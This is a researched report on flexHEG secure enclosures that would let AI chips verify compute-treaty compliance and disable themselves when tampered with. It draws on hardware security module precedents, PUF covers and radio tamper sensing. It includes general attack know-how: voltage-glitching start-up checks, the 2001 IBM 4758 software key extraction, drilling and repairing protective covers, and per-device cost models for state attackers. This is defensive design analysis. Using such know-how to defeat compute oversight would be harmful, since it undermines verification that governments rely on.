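# The flexHEG secure enclosure: protecting AI chips against physical tampering

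## The flexHEG proposal: what the enclosure protects and how it would disable a chip

AI accelerators are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Large models need many of them at once. Meta trained the biggest version of its Llama 3 language model in 2024 on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Only a few companies make such chips, so AI governance researchers have looked for ways to make the chips report on, or limit, what their owners do. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEG, is one of the more ambitious ideas. David "davidad" Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) conceived it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) turned it into an outline design, and a three-part series, commissioned by ARIA, followed in April 2025. The 2024 report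 mentions a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, but its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

The flexHEG proposal is intended mainly for rival governments. Two states might each accept a cap on the computation that goes into any one AI model if the other kept to it. But neither would let the other's inspectors read its data and code, and there is no third party that both trust. A flexHEG device would instead assure each state that the other was complying, through two additions to the accelerator.

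One is the guarantee processor, which the 2024 documents call the secure processor. It is a small general-purpose computer between the accelerator and the outside world, with access to the instructions and data that pass in and out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview that opens the series, proposes making the processor's design open source so that every party can check it for hidden functions. The processor could count the arithmetic operations used to produce a model, add the counts from other devices that worked on the same model, and sign a statement that the total stayed below an agreed limit, without disclosing the figure. It could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking a training run that would exceed the limit.

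The other addition is the secure enclosure, a physical barrier around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor, together with any sensors and response circuits. The security boundary, the surface an attacker has to cross, might surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack.

Without the enclosure, the rest of the flexHEG design would offer little assurance. Other parties can trust a device's signed statements only while the private signing key stays inside it, because an owner who extracts the key can sign false statements about any workload. An owner who can alter the circuits can cheat without the key, by resetting the counter or routing data around the guarantee processor. Physical attacks can also defeat software protections. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack on the check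 that a chip makes at start-up, in which the attacker replaces the firmware, the chip's built-in software, and disturbs the supply voltage while the chip verifies the manufacturer's signature. A chip with no defence against this may accept the false firmware. The attacker may be the owner, with the device in its own building for years, whereas most computer security assumes that the owner wants the machine protected.

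Data centres already use confidential computing, which encrypts data so that even a server's operator should be unable to read it. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim its version withstands sophisticated physical tampering. In 2025, academic teams showed that physical access is enough to defeat confidential computing on current Intel and AMD server processors, using attacks they named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail.

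### Evidence of tampering, or a response to it

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves signs of intrusion that inspectors can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion as it happens and acts immediately. The tamper-evident type probably needs no battery or destructive mechanism, so engineers could develop it faster. However, it helps only where inspectors can reach the chips and where discovering misuse after the fact is acceptable.

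The choice between them depends on the adversary. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to go undetected, while an overt adversary will cheat even if it expects to be detected. In an appendix on threats, Petrie and Aarne apply this distinction to four uses of flexHEG.

Domestic oversight faces the mildest threat. An AI company that wanted to break a national rule would have to confine the plan to a few trusted employees, since anyone else might report it. Corporate deceptions can grow to involve dozens of employees, however, as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests did. The company could also tamper with only as many devices as it could plausibly declare lost when inspectors came. States that verify one another's compliance with a treaty are covert adversaries as well, because a state willing to break the treaty in public has no reason to fool the verification system, but they can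 assign hundreds of specialists to the work. In both settings the threat of discovery deters cheating, so a tamper-evident enclosure may be sufficient. Even an intruder who could open one enclosure without leaving a trace would have to do the same across much of a data centre to gain a useful amount of computing power.

Treaty enforcement is harder because the owner whom the chips are supposed to restrain may one day decide to break the treaty openly. A state that did so could assign thousands of experts to find a flaw, then exploit it on every device it owns, one by one. Broken seals would not deter it, since it would no longer be hiding the breach. The commitment holds only if the enclosure disables each accelerator before the intruder can disable the guarantee processor.

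The remaining use is to protect AI companies' intellectual property, above all model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Having more devices makes this harder, because a thief or a rogue employee inside the data centre may need to compromise only one to steal a valuable model. A seal that reveals the theft a month later does not prevent it, so the enclosure has to erase the keys during the intrusion, though it need not destroy the chip.

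States bound by a flexHEG treaty might also help design the devices, and one of them could plant a weakness. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state steering the design towards an enclosure vulnerable to a particular type of laser attack. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall similar speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They expect such flaws to be harder to spot in physical defences, whose design is a less established science and less open to formal proof.

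Aarne and Petrie's preferred remedy is for the parties to design the enclosure together from scratch and justify each choice to one another. Blocs that cannot cooperate so closely could nest their enclosures. Or each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give the builder a reason to make them strong. This exchange would not suit the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw might let the builder restrict the other side's chips. Aarne and Petrie also propose testing a random sample of finished devices, including checking that tampering triggers the disabling mechanism. If testers sample one device in 1,000 and 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance of sampling at least one compromised device is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. These tests could expose a batch that departs from the agreed design, but they would do much less against a weakness in the design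 itself, since every correctly made device would share it.

### From sensor signal to disabled chip

A tamper-responsive enclosure first detects tampering with sensors. A mesh of fine conductors in the wall, for example, changes its resistance or capacitance when someone cuts it, and other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, irregular voltage or rapid temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest a distributed network in which each sensor can trigger the response separately, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system by defeating one alarm circuit. They estimate that active sensing reacts in around a millisecond.

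The next step is zeroization, the erasure of secret keys and data so that an intruder cannot recover them. The interim report proposes keeping the keys in battery-powered registers, as the best hardware security modules (protected computers that store cryptographic keys) do, and deleting them when the alarm is triggered. The device could then no longer sign anything, and any encrypted data on it would stay unreadable. Other parties need to know that this has happened, or they might later trust the same machine with new secrets. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator send an "all OK" signal at frequent intervals, and that any accelerator that misses a scheduled signal be investigated.

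Erasing keys protects secrets but does not by itself disable the accelerator. Its arithmetic circuits work as well after zeroization as before, so an owner who had removed the guarantee processor might use the bare chip for whatever the treaty forbids. A designer can try to prevent this by making the chip depend on the erased key, for instance by encrypting the firmware or tuning values that the accelerator needs to run. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated adversary. One unencrypted copy of that data, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the manufacturer, could make every chip of that type usable again.

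Hence the optional last step, self-disablement, which makes the accelerator permanently unusable. The documents discuss three main ways to do it.

The simplest way to disable the chip uses large capacitors. They charge while the device runs normally and, when the alarm goes off, discharge into critical components at a voltage the circuits cannot survive. This requires no change to the accelerator's main die (the piece of silicon that carries its circuits), so it suits chips that already exist. It also adds no reactive material to the server. The discharge should be fast, but Petrie and Aarne give no time for it and cite no test on an accelerator. A designer would have to show that the surge ruins the die itself, not just replaceable parts around it.

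Antifuses would spread the damage more widely. An antifuse starts as a gap in a circuit and becomes a permanent connection when a high voltage reaches it. A chip designer could place thousands or millions of them throughout the accelerator so that closing them disables, for example, the multiplication circuits. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues propose drawing the energy from nearby capacitors. They leave open whether an automated focused ion beam, a tool that edits circuits at microscopic scale, could repair antifuses quickly enough to undo the damage across many chips. Discussing a related design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) notes that writing to antifuses depends on an external high-voltage source, which an attacker may be able to disable. Without that voltage, the antifuses would stay open and the chip would keep working. Antifuses must also be part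 of the chip's original design, so manufacturers cannot add them to accelerators already in service.

Nanothermite, a material that reacts rapidly and gives off intense heat when ignited by a small electrical pulse, would destroy the chip, leaving it unambiguously dead and harder to reverse-engineer. Manufacturers could add it during packaging, after the die has been designed. It is also the method with the best evidence on speed. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* describes an add-on module with a printed layer of aluminium and copper oxide nanothermite, mixed with a copper ammine compound. The module breaks up a memory chip within a few milliseconds of detecting an intrusion, with the reaction itself taking less than a millisecond, and it needs no special chip design. The method would be much harder to apply to an accelerator. The interim report's example is a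 die of 820 square millimetres that gives off 700 watts, and a reactive layer on its surface would lie in the path of that heat. According to the same report, nanothermite may also complicate manufacturing and, if poorly designed, raise safety concerns. A false trip, a response set off when no one has tampered, would release a burst of heat inside a working server.

### Loss of power and remote triggering

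Sensors need electricity, so an intruder might try to cut the power and open the enclosure undetected. A battery delays this but eventually runs down. The 2024 designs therefore include a fail-safe that triggers the tamper response if the battery also loses power. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo from the same month as the interim report, sketches a circuit that uses energy to keep the nanothermite from igniting, so the nanothermite ignites when the energy stops.

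A device built this way needs constant power once its protection is active. The memo compares transporting it to refrigerated shipping, because it needs electricity on the way. Spare units in a warehouse would also need constant power, and letting a battery run down would wreck a working accelerator that no one had touched. The interim report suggests putting the battery outside the enclosure where space is short or where technicians have to replace it. This makes upkeep easier but exposes the battery to accidents and sabotage. The damage from a power lapse depends on how the device responds. If it only erases its keys, the owner loses a trusted device but keeps the hardware.

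A mechanism that can destroy accelerators could also be used against their owners. Petrie and Aarne discuss the danger that a state might use flexHEG to sabotage a rival's AI hardware, and compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The guarantee processor would be the obvious target, because it has to accept updates from outside. If it could trigger the tamper response, a single software flaw or set of stolen authorisation keys might let an attacker destroy thousands of chips. The design in the overview by Petrie and colleagues therefore keeps tamper detection and response self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

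The guarantee processor could still stop a chip reversibly, for instance when its owner fails to install a required update. In *flexHEG*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davidad adds that the governing authority should have no secret way to do even this, and that only openly disclosed policies should limit what a chip may run. Separation does not prevent physical sabotage, because with the power-loss fail-safe in place, anyone able to cut the electricity to a warehouse for longer than the batteries last could disable every chip stored there.

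### How the aims changed

The August 2024 memo set the strictest standard. It called for a device that nobody could bypass, even with highly sophisticated physical tampering, "without rendering the computing device permanently inoperable". With such a device, governments could do without central chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections.

The interim report of 23 August 2024 was somewhat less demanding. Petrie and colleagues kept self-disablement in their main design and still regarded an impossible bypass as the ideal, but they also named the easier goal of making circumvention too expensive per device to be worthwhile. Random inspections could add assurance. In a footnote, they allowed that destruction might be unnecessary in some scenarios, if inspecting for signs of tampering was enough to find misuse. They thought it unclear whether a nation state could defeat the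 best existing enclosures.

By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne judged that nation states could probably defeat the enclosure, although the cost per device remained hard to estimate. The plans had also become less ambitious. In the overview, tampering triggers a wipe of secret information, and destroying the chip is an optional setting. The first development project in the technical report is a tamper-evident enclosure that operators could retrofit to existing data centres, using established methods such as seals, locks and cameras. The report gives tamper resistance a lower priority because companies will probably develop it anyway to protect model weights. An enclosure that could withstand an open attack by a state might become a separate project, and governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge whether it is feasible. The enclosure would now count as successful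 if circumventing it cost most actors more than they gained.

In an appendix to the overview, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, explain why they moved away from the original vision of a device that enforced internationally agreed rules entirely by itself, free of software bugs and impervious to tampering. The device would never have to report to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues now think this is infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and many safety properties are too loosely defined to check automatically, so some information has to reach an authority. A guarantee against abusive future rules would require a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that no one could ever correct. States might also see binding rules as a violation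 of their sovereignty.

The objection most relevant to the enclosure is that the original vision depends on essentially flawless physical protection. Aarne and Petrie find it implausible that anyone could justify such confidence in a technology before it had been widely used. Early devices would therefore need occasional inspections. Inspectors would have to know who holds each device and where, which requires a registry and rules out complete privacy. According to Aarne and Petrie, doing without a registry would require perfectly tamper-proof devices that disable themselves beyond repair, a mechanism that always blocks violations, and no concern about AI chips outside the system. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when governments first come to rely on flexHEG.

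The stricter goal still has support. Davidad requires that a chip under physical attack "fail bricked", so that it cannot be used for computing or for recovering data. He thinks this is possible, but concedes that physical security is less clearly achievable than software without exploitable bugs. The 2025 overview also calls for enclosures that resist attacks by highly motivated states. Judging by the technical report's assessment of current products, such an enclosure would have to be better than any in the public literature.

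Other proposals rely less on the enclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that hardware security is especially difficult when the same chip both runs and verifies the work, since stronger protection may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip. It considers separate verification hardware. Petrie's off-switch paper of September 2025 builds the protection into the chip's own circuits. Thousands of small circuits spread through the accelerator would each block an essential operation unless they had recently received a valid licence. Their allowance would start at zero whenever the chip powered on, so a chip without a licence would not run and would not need to be destroyed. An intruder would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie lists six defences against physical tampering for this design,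 with secure enclosures last.

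## Hardware security modules: the model for the enclosure

Banks have dealt with a smaller version of the flexHEG problem for decades. Their computers need secret keys to check the PINs that customers enter at cash machines, but the people who run those computers must not be able to read the keys. So banks keep the keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), which do the calculations inside a tamper-responsive barrier. Petrie and colleagues suggest that one way to build a flexHEG enclosure is to modify an HSM's enclosure to fit a GPU.

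IBM's 4758, a PC plug-in card that cost about $4,000, is an unusually well-documented HSM. In *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, Smith and Weingart (1998) describe its purpose as protecting programs from an adversary with physical access to the card. It also had to let people elsewhere check that they were dealing with a genuine program on a genuine, untampered card. An AI accelerator with flexHEG must meet the same two requirements. According to *Building the IBM 4758 secure coprocessor* (2001), IBM also wanted the card to stay secure for its whole life, not just between resets by the customer's security officers. This matters for flexHEG because the intruders may be the owner's own staff.

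### From metal boxes to conductive meshes

*Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001), a University of Cambridge website, describes the weaker designs that preceded the 4758. Early security modules were little more than microprocessors in strong metal boxes. Opening the lid cut the power, which erased the keys from memory. Intruders could drill through the lid instead, so manufacturers added light and tilt sensors, and later embedded the electronics in epoxy resin. The resin showed damage, but someone left alone with the device for a few minutes could still get through it and read a key. In its µABYSS system, IBM then wound fine wire around the electronics before adding the resin, so that breaking the wire erased the keys.

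In the 4758, IBM replaced the wire with a urethane sheet carrying four overlapping zigzag conductors. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material, so an intruder has trouble locating the conductors and will probably damage them while removing the material. In the slides *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor*, Weingart (1999) recalls that IBM's older designs either were not good enough for the top security rating or could not be manufactured. The new sheet needed new monitoring circuits.

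A monitoring circuit can check a mesh by measuring its resistance. The resistance of a conductor is R = ρL/A, where ρ is the resistivity of the material, L the length and A the cross-sectional area. Cutting the conductor stops the current, so the measured resistance becomes extremely high. A short circuit between two neighbouring sections lets the current skip part of the route, so the resistance falls. Four overlapping patterns make it harder for a drill or probe to pass between the conductors without touching one.

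The circuit can instead measure capacitance, the amount of charge that two nearby conductors hold at a given voltage. For two parallel surfaces, this is roughly C = εA/d, where A is now the area of the facing surfaces, d is the distance between them, and ε is a property of the material in the gap. Bending the wall or removing some of that material changes the capacitance even if every conductor stays intact.

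Both measurements also drift in normal use. The resistance of copper, for example, rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a copper mesh that warms by 50 °C changes by about 20%. A tolerance wide enough to keep the circuit from tripping whenever the device gets hot might miss a small intrusion. Designers can reduce the problem by comparing two conductors that warm up together. Petrie and colleagues write that a feasibility study for accelerators would have to address the effect of high temperatures on sensor calibration.

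### Batteries and environmental sensors

HSMs carry batteries that preserve the keys and keep the sensors running when the host computer is off. IBM puts the batteries where customers can replace them. On the 4758, the backup-battery circuitry was the only part outside the enclosure, according to the University of Cambridge site.

The other sensors guard against attacks that do not have to cut the mesh. Very cold memory can retain its contents for many minutes without power, long enough for an intruder to break through the outer layers. X-rays can have a similar effect. The 4758 therefore has a radiation sensor and erases its keys if it gets too cold. It also moves stored values around, because memory that holds a key in the same place for years can retain a trace of it. Voltage sensors detect when the supply voltage is outside the range in which the circuits behave reliably.

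IBM (2023) gives the exact limits for a more recent card, the 4770, in its security policy. Moderately abnormal conditions cause a "soft tamper", in which the card stops working until conditions return to normal but keeps its keys. More extreme conditions, or penetration of the mesh, cause a "hard tamper", in which the card erases its keys.

| Condition on the IBM 4770 | Card pauses, keys survive | Card erases its keys |
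|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | below 0 °C | below −38 °C |
| High temperature | above 83 °C | above 90 °C |
| High voltage on the 5 V supply | above 5.89 V | above 6.28 V |
| Low voltage on the 5 V supply | below 4.76 V | no limit given |
| Low battery voltage | warning only | below 2.4 V |

An unusually fast temperature change also counts as a hard tamper. Having two tamper levels limits the damage from false trips, since an overheated server room will normally stop the card without ruining it. A dead battery, however, ruins the card just as drilling into it would. The power-loss fail-safe proposed for flexHEG is therefore already in commercial use, though on a device that is much cheaper to lose.

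### From detection to erased keys

The 4770 stores most of its long-term secrets in encrypted form in ordinary flash memory, and keeps the key that decrypts them in a small battery-backed memory built for fast erasure. When a hard tamper occurs, a dedicated controller overwrites this small memory with zeros or random values in less than a millisecond, so the secrets in flash become unreadable without having to be erased. The controller also clears the working memory.

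The card's main firmware is not involved in this response, which only the tamper hardware can trigger. The 2025 flexHEG overview calls for the same separation. Administrators can also erase keys on the 4770 by command, through a separate function.

After a hard tamper, the card is permanently inoperative because its start-up software cannot finish without the erased secrets. It also loses access to the private key it uses to prove its identity, so it can no longer authenticate as a trusted device. However, its processor may be physically undamaged.

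### What a Level 4 certificate covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) certifies cryptographic devices under the FIPS 140 standard, now in its third version, FIPS 140-3. *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, a page from the HSM manufacturer Utimaco, describes Level 4, the highest rating, as the only one designed for places where physical security cannot be guaranteed. A Level 4 device must detect an intrusion as it happens and erase its sensitive data before the intruder can reach it. It must also cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures.

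An independent laboratory does the testing, which for the 4770 included checking the hardness of the enclosure at −42 °C and 93 °C. Each temperature is one degree beyond the point at which the card should already have erased its keys, allowing for sensor tolerances. An intruder therefore cannot soften the casing with heat or make it brittle with cold before attacking it.

Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that IBM's 4758 earned the world's first Level 4 certificate, under the original FIPS 140-1. IBM also sold versions of the card with weaker, Level 3 physical security. Few products have reached Level 4 since. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, from IBM and a small company, Private Machines. The interim report says that these companies' devices were certified under FIPS 140-3, but NIST's entries list them under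 the older FIPS 140-2.

Those certificates have been expiring. NIST has moved *Certificate #4079*, for IBM's 4769, to its historical list. *Certificate #4558* (2023), for the 4770, has an end date of 21 September 2026. The Private Machines device's certificate has an end date of 23 May 2026, according to *ENFORCER R1*, an entry in the sec-certs database of security certificates. Expiry is administrative and does not mean that anyone has found a flaw. Private Machines has submitted a successor, the ENFORCER R2, for certification under FIPS 140-3, and sec-certs listed its review as pending in September 2025.

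Even a current certificate gives a flexHEG designer little evidence about resistance to state attackers. It records that a particular configuration met a fixed list of requirements, but does not estimate how much money, time or expertise an attacker would need to defeat the device. IBM's entry also marks the category "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable, so the certificate covers no claims by IBM about attacks outside the standard's main requirements. In 2006, the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report described Level 4 as sufficient for sensitive but unclassified information, which is less demanding than keeping out another country's intelligence service.

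### A server inside a tamper-sensing membrane

The ENFORCER R1 from Private Machines is closer to what flexHEG needs because its enclosure can hold a whole server board. *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (Private Machines, 2021) describes an inner metal box completely wrapped in a tamper-sensitive membrane, with an outer metal box around both. The inner box has room for a general-purpose motherboard, up to four memory modules and several solid-state drives.

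A small secure microcontroller, the Security Anchor, holds the keys and monitors the membrane. It continually sends a random signal across the membrane and checks what comes back. A break in the membrane changes the result, and the microcontroller erases its keys. Because the signal keeps changing, an intruder cannot fool it by replaying an earlier reading. The microcontroller also monitors temperature and voltage, and it erases its keys if someone penetrates the shield built into its own chip. Private Machines will not reinitialise a unit after tampering. If someone else does, the unit will lack the manufacturer's signed certificates, so users can tell that it is no longer in its certified state.

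The certificate covers less than the product's marketing suggests. HashiCorp's partner page *Private Machines* calls the company's ENFORCER SRX1 the first Level 4 certified "cloud-ready server". But the R1's security policy excludes the server board from the certification and requires it to stay switched off. Turning it on permanently invalidates the certificate and erases most of the keys. NIST therefore certified a protected key store with a switched-off server inside it. The membrane may work just as well when the server is running, but the certificate is not evidence of that. Nor is it evidence that the enclosure can remove a running server's heat.

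### The attack record

Petrie and Aarne write that nobody has publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices. In a footnote, they add that an older IBM coprocessor "was broken", citing the Cambridge website about the 4758. The website shows that the failure was not in the enclosure.

In 2001, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton, two doctoral students at Cambridge, extracted a secret key from a 4758 by exploiting its software interface. The weakness was in the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), a package of financial software that IBM supplied free with the card, and only cards running CCA were vulnerable. Bond and Clayton later wrote that they had not cracked the hardware and remained impressed by its tamper resistance. IBM released a corrected version of CCA in February 2002.

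The certificate had never covered CCA. IBM (1998) states in the 4758's security policy that the validation applied to the hardware and its basic start-up software, and that developers would need separate evaluations for any programs they added. A customer who saw "Level 4" on the card could easily have assumed that the certificate covered CCA too.

FlexHEG could fail in the same way, because the owner can send the guarantee processor any input. If some sequence of valid commands revealed the signing key, the owner could extract it without touching the enclosure, then repeat the attack on every device with almost no extra effort. The makers could correct the software, as IBM did, whereas a weakness in the membrane would remain in every device already built.

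The 4758 case is therefore no evidence against the enclosure. But the lack of a public break is not strong evidence that a state would fail, because manufacturers publish little about their physical defences and an intelligence service that found a way through would have good reason to keep it secret.

### State attackers and the cost per device

The interim report left open whether states could defeat the best enclosures. Petrie and Aarne later judged that states probably could. Neither document cites a successful attack on a current enclosure or a test that explains the change, so both views are informed guesses.

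For many uses of flexHEG, the difficulty of attacking each device matters more than whether an attack is possible. Petrie and Aarne estimate that escaping a restriction on computing might require modifying thousands or millions of accelerators, and that the difficulty would depend on the success rate, the available equipment, and the time and money each modification takes.

Suppose an attacker spends F on developing a method and c on each attempt, and that a fraction p of attempts succeed. Each failure destroys an accelerator worth V. Obtaining n unrestricted accelerators then costs about

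F + nc/p + nV(1 − p)/p.

As an invented example, let F be $50 million, c $20,000, V $30,000 and p one half. A single unrestricted accelerator then costs about $50.07 million, nearly all of it for development. Ten thousand cost $750 million, or $75,000 each, and require 20,000 attempts. If each attempt takes a team one day, 20 teams need 1,000 days, which gives other states time to notice and respond.

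The result depends heavily on how much the attacker has practised. If practice cut the cost of an attempt to $1,000 and raised the success rate to 90%, the same 10,000 accelerators would cost about $94 million in total. A state that owns the devices can practise on as many as it is willing to lose. A tamper-evident enclosure would be cheaper still to defeat, because failed attempts would not destroy the chip. Putting several accelerators in one enclosure also lowers the cost, because one successful opening frees all of them.

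To be useful to designers, a test of a flexHEG enclosure would therefore have to report whether a team got in, how long the tenth or hundredth opening took, and how many devices the team ruined on the way. The published Level 4 certificates don't give the times or the number of devices ruined.

### How an accelerator differs from an HSM

An HSM is worth attacking for its secrets. Once it has erased them, a thief is left with an inexpensive card, so IBM's HSMs don't need to do anything more. An accelerator would still be valuable without its secrets, so it would also need to disable itself.

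An HSM is also easy to replace. The 4770 can export its users' keys in encrypted form for storage elsewhere, and it can split a key into parts so that restoring it takes several people. A bank that loses a card to a false trip can therefore load its keys onto a new one. If a false trip destroys an accelerator, backups can't reduce the cost of buying another.

An accelerator also has to move more data across its security boundary than an HSM does. The ENFORCER R1 connects to the outside through two ribbon cables, while an Nvidia H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs. Petrie and colleagues warn that such connections may be more extensive or delicate than an HSM's.

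The largest physical difference between HSMs and AI chips is heat. A later version of the 4758 ran on a 99 MHz processor compatible with Intel's 486, a chip family from 1989, and IBM could seal it in layers of plastic and resin. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Wrapping it in the same materials would trap that heat, and a heavy workload could then set off the temperature sensors that HSMs use to detect attacks.

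## Other ways to detect tampering: PUF covers, radio sensing, shielded chips and seals

The mesh around a hardware security module needs a battery, which complicates shipping. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues explain that the factory has to switch on the monitoring before the module ships. Heat, cold or vibration in transit can then cause a false alarm, so manufacturers typically send these modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) add that the monitoring circuit runs on so little power that it cannot measure the enclosure very sensitively. They would rather put research effort into enclosures that need no power while the device is off.

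### Covers that generate the key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns tiny manufacturing variations in an object into a secret key. Each time the device starts, it measures the object and works out the key again instead of storing it. If the object is the enclosure itself, damaging it changes the measurements, and the device can no longer recover the key.

Immler and colleagues made such a cover in 2019 from flexible circuit board, a standard commercial material. It is 14 cm square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. It contains 16 transmitting and 16 receiving electrodes, each a mesh of copper tracks 0.1 mm wide. These cross at 256 points, where the circuit can measure capacitance. The capacitance at each point is about 50 picofarads, which an attacker could guess. The secret is in the small differences between neighbouring points, which are at most 132 femtofarads, or less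 than 0.3% of the capacitance at each point.

To measure such a small difference, the circuit drives two neighbouring transmitting electrodes with equal and opposite voltages. If their capacitances to a receiving electrode are C and C + ΔC, the current that arrives there is proportional to

C − (C + ΔC) = −ΔC.

The common part cancels, and each cover yields 128 differences. The circuit rounds each difference to one of 40 intervals, and the key is derived from the list of intervals. Rounding and error correction keep the key stable despite electrical noise and temperature changes, but very slight damage may also leave the key unchanged. Immler and colleagues report at least 3.46 bits of unpredictability per difference, which would total about 440 bits for the whole cover if the differences were independent.

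The researchers measured 115 covers and then drilled into several. They aimed to detect holes as small as 0.3 mm across, in line with existing products and certification rules. One hole of that size, near the start of an electrode, changed 127 of the 128 values. Another, in the middle of an electrode, changed 47. They expect any unrepaired hole of that size to destroy at least 23 values, or 80 bits of the key. A separate check for broken tracks also caught every hole that cut an electrode.

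Repairing the cover after drilling reduced the number of bits an intruder would have to guess. In one trial, Immler and colleagues drilled a 5 mm hole, reconnected the cut tracks and held a probe over a chip underneath. They made the task easier by doing part of the repair before mounting the cover. Eighteen values were still wrong, which left 62 bits missing, and they concede that a search of that size is no longer infeasible. After they repaired a 0.3 mm hole, only eight values were wrong, which by the same calculation leaves about 28 bits missing. An ordinary computer could try the roughly 200 million combinations, but the intruder would still have to read the other 120 values through the hole.

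In both trials, a check on the full capacitance of each point would have triggered the alarm. An intruder may manage to disable the alarm circuit, but that would not restore the lost part of the key. Immler and colleagues aimed for security comparable to Level 3 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard, one level below the best HSMs, and do not claim to stop every attack.

The main attraction of a PUF cover for an AI accelerator is that the accelerator could sit in a warehouse for years without a battery. A power cut would not ruin it either.

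Petrie and Aarne doubt that a PUF cover would be enough by itself, partly because deriving the key might take seconds, while active sensors respond in about a millisecond. The 2019 cover's start-up measurement took only 384 milliseconds, even though the circuit measured everything ten times to reduce noise. Once the device is running, the cover no longer relies on key derivation. The same electrodes work as an active sensor that can scan the whole cover in about 38 milliseconds, with a faster check for broken tracks, and an alarm erases the secrets in working memory. That is still slow compared with a battery-backed mesh, but Immler and colleagues estimate that measuring the electrodes in parallel would cut a scan to under 5 milliseconds.

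Another weakness is that the key has to be in the chip's wires and registers while the device uses it, and a fine probe or a laser could read it there. A PUF that can generate many different keys does not solve this, because the device needs the same key each time it decrypts the same stored data. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

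Losing the PUF key, like zeroization, leaves the chip itself working, and an owner with a leaked copy of its firmware could still use it. A PUF cover is therefore better suited to protecting model weights and signing keys than to enforcing a treaty against an owner who wants the bare chip.

The technology also needs more engineering. *Physical unclonable functions*, a 2019 Chaos Computer Club talk by a doctoral researcher in the field, lists ageing and sensitivity to the environment among the drawbacks of PUFs. *FORTRESS*, a paper on a PUF envelope with a built-in sensor, reports progress on certain aspects of these enclosures and addresses how to combine them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Immler and Petrie co-wrote, still lists robust protection against tampering among the open problems.

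### Radio waves inside the case

A cover has to wrap the thing it protects, which is awkward when that thing is a whole server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tried using the server's metal case instead. One antenna inside the case transmits and another receives. The waves bounce off the walls, boards and cables, so the received signal depends on the position of everything inside. A foreign object changes some of the paths, which changes the strength of the signal at certain frequencies.

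The system records a reference signal when the case is known to be intact, then keeps comparing new readings with it. If the strength at one frequency was b in the reference and is now a, the measure of change that Staat and colleagues use works out as

d = (a − b)² / (a² + b²).

The measure d is 0 when nothing has changed and approaches 1 when the two readings are very different. A 10% rise in strength gives a d of about 0.0045. Because d is relative, faint frequencies count as much as strong ones. The system averages d over all the frequencies and raises the alarm when the average passes a threshold.

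In the tests, a robot lowered metal needles through holes drilled in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. Detection was harder in a running Dell server, because its fans and changing temperature also disturb the waves. There the team pushed a 1 mm thick needle in 40 mm and repeated the test for ten days while the processors alternated between idling and full load. Before the test, they took 300 readings of the intact server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most.

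The threshold was just high enough to avoid any false alarm. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on the day. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

The 117 positions were the favourable ones among the 170 usable holes in the server's lid. Most of the others were above regions that the antennas covered poorly, which more antennas might fix. The system is also weak near the walls of the case. In the empty box, a needle had little effect until it was about 10 mm inside. Staat and colleagues point out that the server's main circuit board lies near the bottom, so an intruder might reach it undetected from below.

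Petrie and Aarne caution that the tests used only metal probes. Staat and colleagues had also noted this, and deferred tests of probes made mostly of plastic, which disturb radio waves less. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) reports further tests on a desktop computer, but these also used metal needles, so this gap in the testing remains.

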